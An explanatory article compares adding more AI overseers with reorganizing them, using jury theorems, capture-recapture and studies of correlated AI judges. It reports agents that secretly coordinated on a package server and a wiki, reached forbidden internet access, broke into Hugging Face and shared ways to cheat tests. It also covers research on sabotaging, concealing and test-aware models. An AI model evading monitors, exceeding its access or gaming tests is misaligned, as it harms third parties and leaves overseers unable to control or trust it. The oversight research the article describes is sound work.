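# Adding more overseers or reorganizing oversight: which catches more failures

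## The two ways to strengthen oversight

Oversight of an AI system means checking its outputs and actions, and stepping in when something is wrong. An overseer is any person or AI system that does this checking, such as a contractor who rates a chatbot's answers, a program that monitors an AI agent while it works, an auditor, or a red-teamer who attacks the system to find weaknesses. A failure is any output or behaviour that overseers ought to catch, from a made-up citation to a break-in at another company. Overseers miss failures, and an organization with money to spend on the problem can either add more overseers of the same kind or reorganize the ones it has.

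*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervening means correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else. In this framework, whether an overseer deals with an error depends on how detectable the error is, how able the overseer is to identify it, and how well the available interventions work. In one of its examples, a senior radiologist audits an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. The radiologist might have no visible sign of a mistake, might misread the sign, or might spot the mistake too late to help the patient.

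AI systems now do much of the monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers that monitor the company's internal models: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally people.

OpenAI's oversight also failed in one well-documented case. In the spring of 2026 the company was training and testing agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on isolated virtual computers. Most were not supposed to communicate with one another, and many were not allowed to use the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal server for software packages, asking other agents for a missing file, and the server became a message board. In late May a team inside the company saw an agent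 using the board, as well as some forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the server out, the company opened a security incident, but the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed. Their staff rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

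A team had seen the board in May, but what it knew did not reach the people who needed it in July. It is hard to see how a second team observing the same thing would have changed that. The failure can also be read as a shortage of watchers, and OpenAI did respond in part by putting much more computation into monitoring its models' written reasoning.

### Judging a case and searching for failures

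After the incident, OpenAI tuned its monitors to the behaviour it had discovered and ran them over the old training records. The results showed that severe cases of unauthorized messaging between agents had become more common during one training run. This search had a known kind of failure to look for, whereas in May nobody had listed agents building a message board out of a package server as something to check.

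Oversight involves two jobs, judging and searching, and adding overseers affects them differently. In judging, an overseer decides whether a transcript, the record of one agent's run, is sound. Several overseers can judge the same transcript, and their agreement is some evidence that they are right. In searching, which includes red-teaming and much auditing, an overseer examines a whole system, or a large amount of its behaviour, for failures that nobody has listed. Only one overseer needs to find a failure, provided that someone can confirm it. If two overseers find the same one, most of the second overseer's effort is wasted.

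A second OpenAI case shows how separate the jobs can be. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the open web for signs of unauthorized agent behaviour, with no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems. *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that they found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that agents had been using to swap ways of cheating on their tests. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had published it.

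A human moderator of the wiki had seen those pages months earlier. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the moderator noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. The moderator correctly judged that the pages didn't belong on the wiki, but exposing the agents would have required asking a different question.

TNW concludes that no automated monitoring caught the activity, but the evidence does not fully support this. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. Nolan also relays accounts from unnamed employees who had known about the activity for weeks. The public learned of it through two people who went looking.

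The jobs can overlap. OpenAI's alignment blog describes AI reviewers that read millions of conversations and explain what went wrong in each, without a fixed list of faults. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's written rules for model behaviour, so the reviewers can use mood as a hint about where to look. Users seemed unable to notice some of the problems the reviewers reported.

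### Adding overseers and restructuring them

The simplest way to use several overseers is flat aggregation, in which they all do the same job separately and a simple rule combines their answers: a majority vote, an average of their scores, or the any-flag rule, which flags a case if at least one overseer does. The rule matters most when few overseers can see a failure. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models hide backdoors (code that gives a wrong result on an input the attacker chose) in short programs and had other models audit the programs. Only three of the auditing models identified one of these backdoors. A majority vote could easily have overruled their three flags. The any-flag rule would have kept them, along with every false alarm that any auditor raised.

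Restructuring means changing what each overseer reviews, what information they have, when they review it and what they are responsible for, rather than the number of overseers. The mildest form is better pooling of their judgments. The overseers do the same work, but the organization gives more weight to those with a good record or lets them confer before they decide. Specialization gives overseers different questions or different evidence, so that one reads an agent's stated reasoning while another reads the network logs. An organization can also arrange overseers in tiers, where cheaper ones review every case first and refer some to stronger ones.

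Adversarial oversight rewards one party for exposing another's mistakes, as when two AI systems debate in front of a judge. Recursive oversight is for systems stronger than any available overseer. People or trusted models check a slightly stronger model, which then helps check a stronger one, and so on. Assigned responsibility gives a named person or team the duty to act on what the overseers find. It doesn't help anyone see more, but in the Hugging Face case it is relevant to the step that went wrong between May and July.

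### A thousand transcripts

In a hypothetical case, an organization has 1,000 agent transcripts, 50 of which contain a failure. The kind of reviewer it employs cannot detect 15 of these failures, perhaps because the evidence is in a log that these reviewers never open. Each reviewer catches each of the other 35 with probability 4/7, or 20 on average, and wrongly flags 5% of the transcripts without failures.

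| Transcripts | Number | One reviewer flags (average) | One reviewer passes (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures this kind of reviewer can see | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Failures invisible to this kind of reviewer | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Sound transcripts | 950 | 47.5 | 902.5 |

The detection rate is the share of real failures that an arrangement of overseers catches, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags, here 5%. Sound transcripts are much more common than failures, so even a 5% rate makes 47.5 of the reviewer's 67.5 flags mistaken, and somebody has to follow up every flag.

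Accuracy alone would not show most of this. The reviewer is right on about 92% of the transcripts, but a reviewer who never flagged anything would be right on 95% and catch no failures.

Now the organization hires a second reviewer of the same kind to read the same pile. The marginal return is the number of extra failures caught by adding one more overseer or unit of budget, in this case the second reviewer. On average it is between 0, if the second reviewer catches exactly what the first one caught, and 15, if the two miss entirely different failures among the visible 35. The number depends on correlated errors, the tendency of overseers to be wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their mistakes were independent.

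The 15 invisible failures are a shared blind spot, meaning that no overseer of a given kind can see them, however many the organization adds. Reviewers of this kind can therefore detect at most 35 of the 50 failures, or 70%. Some kinds of restructuring could raise this limit, such as giving one reviewer the missing log. Merely reweighting the reviewers' votes could not, because they would still lack the log.

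A second reviewer also doubles the reading, from 1,000 transcripts to 2,000. A fair comparison therefore sets two ordinary reviewers against another arrangement that uses the same amount of labour, computation or money, such as one ordinary reviewer plus a colleague who spends an equal number of hours on fewer transcripts with the log open. Without this equal-resource comparison, a clever structure can look good simply because it used more resources. AI overseers mostly use computation, and the amount can be large. TNW reports that OpenAI has accepted a 20% overhead for its new safety monitoring.

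In the example, the organization knows that there are 50 failures, which is unrealistic. A real organization knows only about the failures its overseers have flagged, unless it plants some to see how many they catch.

### Where the two expectations come from

Raymond (1997) gave the hope that more overseers will catch more failures a famous slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". It comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system. The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* states more carefully that, with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, someone will characterize almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, pointed out that these are often two different people, and thought finding the problem was harder.

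Raymond attributes the benefit of more testers to their variety. Each one stresses the program in a slightly different way and brings different tools, so a bug that looks hard to the lead developer may be easy for someone else. The testers also need little contact with one another, so adding them avoids the extra management that a growing team usually needs. This is a real argument for keeping the structure flat.

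The essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. Raymond reasons that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many contributors, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. He is inferring this from one project, whose contributors, as he acknowledges, had selected themselves for interest and skill. Later data offer some support for the idea. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 programs that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. They found that each researcher discovers only a limited number of flaws, so the programs benefit from having many researchers.

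For judging, the argument for using more people is much older and comes with a proof, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one (counting only odd sizes), and the chance approaches certainty as the jury grows.

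The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the last condition rarely holds. Even with secret ballots, jurors who have never spoken to each other hear the same witness, think in the same concepts and sit in the same hot room, and if the witness is a convincing liar they tend to go wrong together. A common refinement of the theorem also requires jurors to be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The transcript reviewer meets the second requirement, at 95%, but not the first, at 40%. The entry treats the claim that huge groups are infallible as untenable, but the claim that larger groups do better as defensible on more modest assumptions.

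One argument for organizing oversight is that some failures do not show up in any single case. An AI system may treat one group of applicants worse than another through decisions that each look reasonable, and only someone who sees the aggregate will notice. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for at least three layers of oversight: people who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who follow the system's behaviour over weeks, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. They hold that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that organizations have to designate overseers, train them and divide the tasks explicitly. Otherwise, there can be an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

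This framework is reasoned from earlier research and expert discussion. It includes no count of how many more failures a layered arrangement catches than a flat one of equal cost. Adding structure also creates new ways to fail, since a case can get lost at every handover. Engels and colleagues model recursive oversight as succeeding only if every level succeeds. If three levels each work 90% of the time, all three will work together only about 73% of the time, although adding levels also narrows the gap each one has to bridge.

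## Measuring what the present overseers miss

Before choosing between another reviewer and a new arrangement, an organization needs to know what share of failures it catches now and why it misses the rest. It can draw a random sample of the cases that reviewers passed and examine each one exhaustively. In the example of the 1,000 transcripts, a reviewer passes about 930, of which 30 contain a failure, so examining 100 of them would find roughly three. This is slow, but it finds failures that occurred naturally, and the reasons reviewers missed them are useful. Planting known failures among the cases for reviewers to catch usually takes less work.

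### Planting failures

Airports routinely measure what their X-ray operators miss. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Operators whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain.

For AI oversight, the first task is to list the kinds of failure to plant. Some can come from past incidents, such as an agent leaving a note for other agents on a package server. An organization that plants only the kinds of failure its reviewers have already caught will overestimate how much they catch, so the list should also include failures that outsiders or accidents exposed, and failures that the organization fears but nobody has seen yet.

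Someone then has to check that each planted failure is a real failure. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 AI models as reviewers of code that describes computer hardware. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs were sound and had failed their automatic tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

The test also needs clean cases, since a reviewer who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In a trial described in *CrossAudit* (2026), AI auditors of scientific work blocked all ten clean pieces they received. The trial's blinding also failed because a misconfigured file exposed the answer key, which anyone could have reconstructed from a public program anyway. Overseers should not know which cases are planted, and with AI overseers this means keeping the key out of every folder they can open.

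Human overseers miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, so the proportion of planted cases affects the test's results. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test in which half the cases are planted failures would therefore underestimate how often people miss failures in their ordinary work. At a realistic rate of 1%, however, 50 planted failures would require 5,000 cases, which may mean spreading the test over months.

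Planting known failures can also improve the performance it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding displays with a known T, followed by feedback, raised detection in the ordinary displays without adding false alarms. When people looked for two different letters, detection improved mainly for the letter planted more often. An organization that keeps planting one kind of failure could therefore see its score rise even if its reviewers got no better at catching other kinds.

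Finally, each test case should contain about as many failures as a real one would. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the AI model Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the security flaws in files with one flaw each, but only 46% in files with nine.

### What counts as a catch

For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert ran ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions containing 33 planted flaws. In each of 104 audits, a person spent 90 minutes on the full record of one experiment, with AI assistance and the option of running code, and gave a probability that it was sabotaged and up to five guesses about how.

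If rating a record at least 50% likely to be sabotaged counts as flagging it, the auditors flagged 55% of the sabotaged records they saw and 35% of the honest ones. They fully identified a given flaw only 17% of the time, and 16 of the 33 flaws were not even partially identified by anyone. The relevant detection rate is 55% if a flag leads to a complete rerun of the experiment, and 17% if somebody has to repair the flaw from the auditor's description. An auditor can also identify a flaw without flagging the record. One correctly explained how an experiment had gone wrong but still thought it more likely honest than sabotaged.

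The auditors knew that each experiment had about a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of experiments were sabotaged and the auditors behaved the same way, just 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

Grading the answers also adds some uncertainty. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.39 between its raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and presents it next to the result as a factor in how much weight the result deserves.

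### Results by kind of failure

An overall detection rate depends heavily on which failures the test includes. If testers planted only failures that the transcript reviewer can see, they would measure a rate of 57%, when the true rate is 40%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted failures in whole models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations that displayed it, and others from invented documents that described it. When asked, the document-trained models confessed 51% of the time and the conversation-trained ones 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method had the model imitate answers with the confession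 edited out, and the harsher one, called KTO, also penalized answers that confessed. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods produced 56 models.

An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and a second AI model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran this 16 times per model with each set of investigative tools. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned them from conversations and had the harsher training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference comes from how the researchers trained the models.

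Identification rates varied even more between behaviours. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

It's unclear which of these models most resembles one that has gone wrong naturally, so neither 51% nor 22% can be taken as the detection rate for real audits. The success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model in the set has a hidden behaviour and the investigator gets ten guesses. An error in the training data used to plant the behaviours also caused some models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by scanning the audit transcripts, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

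Overseers who catch one kind of failure may miss another in the same case. In one of the sabotaged experiments that Shenoy and colleagues used, four of five auditors fully identified a learning rate that was much too low, and the fifth partly identified it. None of the five noticed either of the other two major flaws.

Reporting results by kind of failure shows an organization where its overseers are weak, but not how common each kind is in real life. Calculating the overall catch rate of 40% from the rates of 57% for visible failures and 0% for invisible ones requires knowing that 70% of natural failures are visible, and planted tests cannot measure that share.

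### How many planted failures are enough

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audits with a much smaller set. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of being one and each benign model a less than 50% chance.

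The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarized thousands of them. This kind of miss needs a different fix from one where the overseer never saw the evidence.

Catching three saboteurs out of three leaves the audit's true catch rate uncertain. If the audit catches such saboteurs with probability *p*, it catches three in a row with probability *p*³. At *p* = 29%, that would happen 2.5% of the time, so the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 29% to 100%. Clearing two benign models out of two is compatible with a false alarm rate from 0 to 84%. The automated agent's one in three has an interval of 1% to 91%, which covers most of Bowman's. The best evidence that the human mattered is therefore the account of where the agent's findings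 got lost.

| Planted failures | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% to 17% |
| 50 | 30 | 45% to 74% |
| 370 | 222 | 55% to 65% |

Twenty planted failures of one kind are enough to expose a near-total blind spot. Modest improvements are much more expensive to confirm. Suppose that one arrangement catches 60% and another 70%, and the organization wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none. If each arrangement gets its own set of planted failures, the number in each set is about

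(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

or roughly 700 in total. Giving both arrangements the same failures can reduce this, because only the failures that one catches and the other misses affect the comparison. If the better arrangement catches everything the other does plus a further 10%, about 80 failures will do. If they differ on 20% of the failures, the organization needs about 155, and if their catches are unrelated, it needs about as many as one of the separate sets.

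All these figures are calculated as if each planted failure were an independent draw. Sixteen runs on one AuditBench model give a good idea of how easy that model's behaviour is to find, but the benchmark still has only 14 behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues allowed for this kind of repetition when they estimated how often an audit of a sabotaged record would show more suspicion than an audit of an honest one. Their estimate was 59%, where guessing gives 50%, but the interval ran from 37% to 77% even with 104 audits.

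### Planted failures and natural ones

Direct comparisons suggest that planted failures are often easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud compared natural and artificial bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. The natural ones were mistakes by AI code generators, and the artificial ones came from a single automatic change, such as swapping an operator. The 12 AI reviewers together missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, so a test using only artificial bugs would have put the miss rate at about a third of the rate for natural bugs. One plausible reason is that AI-written bugs sit inside code that looks right throughout. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that fuzzers, programs that feed odd inputs to software until it crashes, generally took less time to find planted bugs than natural ones.

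*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports 30 AI agent runs with no planted failures, in which 11 failures occurred naturally. The behavioural monitors ranked these failures no better than chance and caught one of three fabricated figures.

Planted failures can also be harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, particularly when the person planting them tries to hide them. Shenoy and colleagues' saboteur knew the honest result beforehand and had unlimited time to think.

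The saboteurs in the Anthropic audit were easier to catch because they made no effort to conceal what they did and also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to the company, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. But the benign models were more erratic than Anthropic's released ones, so the saboteurs stood out less. A model that recognizes the test and behaves well until it is over would be harder to catch in a future audit.

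Planted failures may give the wrong ranking of two arrangements, as well as the wrong absolute rates. In AuditBench, tools that helped the investigator with document-trained models often made it worse on the hardest group, where nine of twelve tools did worse than plain chat. A ranking is more reliable when it holds across several kinds of planted failure.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

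Capture-recapture avoids planting altogether. Ecologists use it to count animals, and Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its introduction to software inspection to 1992. Two reviewers, A and B, read the same material separately. If B's findings are a fair sample of all the failures, then the share of them that A also found is an estimate of A's detection rate. Dividing A's findings by that rate gives

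estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

In the transcript example, each reviewer finds 20 failures on average. If they succeed or fail independently on the 35 visible ones, both find the same 35 × 4/7 × 4/7, or about 11.4. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 20 / 11.4 = 35. Together they have found 28.6 different failures, so the organization concludes that it has caught 82% and that about six remain. In fact it has caught 57% and 21 remain, because the estimate leaves out the 15 invisible failures.

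The method also requires counting only confirmed failures. If the organization counted every flag, including the 47.5 mistaken ones from each reviewer, the estimate would rise to about 330.

Differences in how hard failures are to find make the estimate too low. Suppose that 15 of the 35 visible failures are so obvious that both reviewers always catch them, while each reviewer catches any of the other 20 only a quarter of the time. Each still finds 20 on average, but they now have about 16 in common, and the estimate drops to 25. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the estimates come out too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four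 inspectors. Specialized reviewers can make the estimate too high, because people who look for different things find fewer failures in common.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied capture-recapture to AI agents, using the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. In one study, the agent could run many actions through a single tool call, and no log listed them individually. The 95% intervals contained the true number only 76% of the time, compared with 95% in runs without that tool, and nothing in the estimates revealed the problem. So when reviewers do the same job, an estimate that many failures remain is a reason to keep looking, but an estimate that few remain is weak reassurance.

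### Agreement between overseers

Organizations often measure how much their reviewers agree, because this requires no answer key. The two transcript reviewers would agree on about 89% of the 1,000 transcripts. They would agree on only about half of the 35 visible failures, but on all 15 invisible ones, because both would miss them.

AI reviewers can be just as consistent in their mistakes. Mahmud asked each of three models for five separate verdicts on every hardware design, and 93–94% of designs received five identical answers. Taking the majority verdict did not improve accuracy because the models mostly repeated the same errors. Such correlated errors also reduce the effective number of overseers, which is the number of fully independent overseers that would provide as much information as the group.

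Disagreement is more informative, because when two reviewers give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. The transcript reviewers disagree on about 107 cases, so they must average at least 54 errors each. The true average is about 78. Many organizations would sensibly send those 107 cases to a senior colleague, but none of the 15 invisible failures would be among them.

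## What one more judge adds to a panel

When several overseers judge the same case, Condorcet's jury theorem gives an ideal figure for what each extra one is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a juror is right and *n* the number of jurors, with *n* odd so that votes never tie. The majority is right when more than half the jurors are, so

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, adding up the terms from m = (n + 1)/2 to m = n

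where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick which *m* jurors are right. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

The theorem requires competent jurors, meaning that *p* exceeds one half. Two jurors added to an existing jury can change the verdict only if a single vote decided it and both of them side with the minority. The chance that they correct a wrong verdict, divided by the chance that they overturn a right one, is *p* / (1 − *p*). Adding a pair therefore makes the majority more accurate if *p* is above one half and less accurate if it is below.

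It also requires independent jurors. The formula multiplies the jurors' chances together, which is valid only if one juror's being mistaken doesn't change the chance that another is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why it is hard to meet both conditions at once. If we consider only trials in which a shared witness is a convincing liar, the correlation the witness creates between jurors disappears, because the shared cause no longer varies. But each juror in those trials is probably wrong, so competence fails. In any given case, a very large jury is almost certain to reach the verdict that each juror is more likely to reach. Its accuracy therefore approaches the share of cases in which that verdict is correct, which may be well below 100%.

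### Majority votes and single flags

Suppose nine reviewers work independently, each with the running example's 40% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate, and every failure is equally hard to see. How many failures the panel catches then depends heavily on how many reviewers must flag a case before it counts as flagged.

| Flags needed, out of nine reviewers | Failures caught | Sound cases flagged |
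|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-flag rule) | 99% | 37% |
| 2 | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.8% |
| 5 (majority vote) | 27% | 0.003% |

Under a majority vote, nine reviewers catch fewer failures than one of them would alone, because each is more likely than not to miss any given failure. The any-flag rule catches nearly every failure, but it flags more than a third of the sound cases. Requiring two flags looks like an excellent compromise, because it catches more than twice as many failures as a single reviewer with a false alarm rate close to that reviewer's 5%.

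Real panels do much worse than this, because the failures that are hard for one judge to see tend to be hard for the others too.

### Adding reviewers who share a blind spot

Each reviewer in the running example has a 4/7 chance of catching any of the 35 visible failures and no chance of catching the other 15. If *k* of them work independently under the any-flag rule, they catch 35 × (1 − (3/7)ᵏ) failures on average.

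| Reviewers | Failures caught | Added by the last reviewer | Sound transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 28.6 | 8.6 | 92.6 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 3.7 | 135.5 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 1.6 | 176.2 |
| 9 | 35.0 | 0.02 | 351.3 |

Each added reviewer catches 4/7 of the visible failures that the others missed, so the number of new catches falls quickly. But each adds nearly as many false alarms as the one before. The second reviewer adds about five new false alarms for every new failure caught, and the fourth adds 26. False alarms build up more slowly if reviewers tend to flag the same sound transcripts. The time spent checking false alarms therefore counts against adding a fourth reviewer.

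Nine reviewers together catch 70% of all failures here, compared with 99% when every failure was equally hard to catch. But a majority vote catches more than before, 23.5 of the 50 failures (47%) compared with 27%, because each reviewer is more likely than not to catch a visible failure. Individual reviewers catch 40% of failures on average in both calculations. To predict what a panel will catch, an organization therefore needs to know both how often its reviewers miss failures and how those misses overlap.

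### The effective number of judges

A correlation, φ, can summarize how much two judges' errors overlap. Each judge has a list with a 1 for each case they got wrong and a 0 for each case they got right, and φ is the correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

Suppose that *k* judges' lists each have variance σ² and that φ is the average correlation between pairs. The average of the *k* lists then has variance

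(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

because each judge contributes some variance alone and each pair adds more through their shared errors. The average of *n* independent judges would have variance σ² / *n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/φ but never passes it. A panel can be worth at most ten independent judges if φ is 0.1, and at most two if φ is 0.5.

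In the transcript example, two reviewers both miss 21.4 of the 50 failures on average, compared with 18 if their misses were unrelated. That gives a φ of 0.29 and a ceiling of 3.5 effective reviewers. The reviewers have never met or copied each other, so the shared blind spot produces all of the correlation.

The effective number describes how steady a panel's average is, not the panel's detection rate. It is a poor guide to the any-flag rule, because under that rule one unusual overseer can matter more than how similar the members typically are.

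### Panels of nine and thirty-two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ for nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was language inference, in which the judge reads one sentence and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label.

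Each judge was wrong on roughly a third of the items, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.391. When one typical member of this panel errs, another errs about 59% of the time, compared with about 32% if their errors were independent. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6. On average, the second judge added 0.45 of an independent vote, the third added 0.24, and the last four together added 0.22.

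All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The nine gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. An organization that approves a case because all nine of its judges did is relying on much weaker evidence than it seems to have. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that treats correlated judges as independent can keep getting a fixed share of items wrong, however many judges are added.

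Kohli also simulated what the majority would score if the judges voted independently. The simulation kept each judge's own pattern of mistakes and let that pattern vary with how much people had disagreed about an item. On MNLI, the main set of items, the simulated majority scored 94% and the real panel scored 72%. Kohli repeated the measurement on three other sets. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for an event, and in RewardBench, the better of two AI responses.

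| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on MNLI and clearly beat it on the other three tasks, with a ninth as many judgments. Removing one judge improved the MNLI panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one unstable method that did better on one task but worse than a plain vote on another.

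Differences in item difficulty explain only 7% of the MNLI shortfall when Kohli sorts the items into three levels, and 13.5% with ten levels. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so an item that is easy for people and hard for language models still counts as unexplained correlation. This hardly matters to an organization buying judges, since the judges fail together either way. Ambiguity in the answer key doesn't account for the result either. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

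The comparison with people is less secure. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as the AI panel. But this estimate uses ten labels drawn at random from each item's hundred, rather than following individual annotators from item to item, which removes any tendency of two particular people to make the same mistakes. The same crowd also produced the answer key. A human panel probably does have less correlated errors than these models, but the experiment can't show by how much.

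Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel more than three times the size of Kohli's that included recent models such as Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and versions of GPT-5.6. On the same three kinds of language-inference items, the 32 judges were equivalent to 2.0, 2.2 and 2.0 independent ones by the formula above, no more effective votes than Kohli's panel had. These figures imply a φ between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel on those tasks.

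Li and colleagues also matched the panel to people in two other ways and got larger numbers. One compares the spread of the panel's answers with the full spread of human answers. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a good panel would split its votes about the same way, and the method finds how many randomly drawn people would come equally close. The other measures how much the judges' departures from the human answers vary, whether or not they cancel out.

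| Task | Matching right-or-wrong errors | Matching the spread of human answers | Matching the variety of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| SNLI | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Toxic comments (different panel of 32) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

A small example shows why variety can mislead. Suppose people split evenly on four yes-or-no items, and a panel consists of two pairs of judges. The members of each pair always give identical answers in one version of the panel and opposite answers in another. The measure of variety squares the correlations, which removes their sign, so both versions get the same rating. But the opposite answers cancel out and reproduce the even human split exactly, while the identical answers leave a substantial error.

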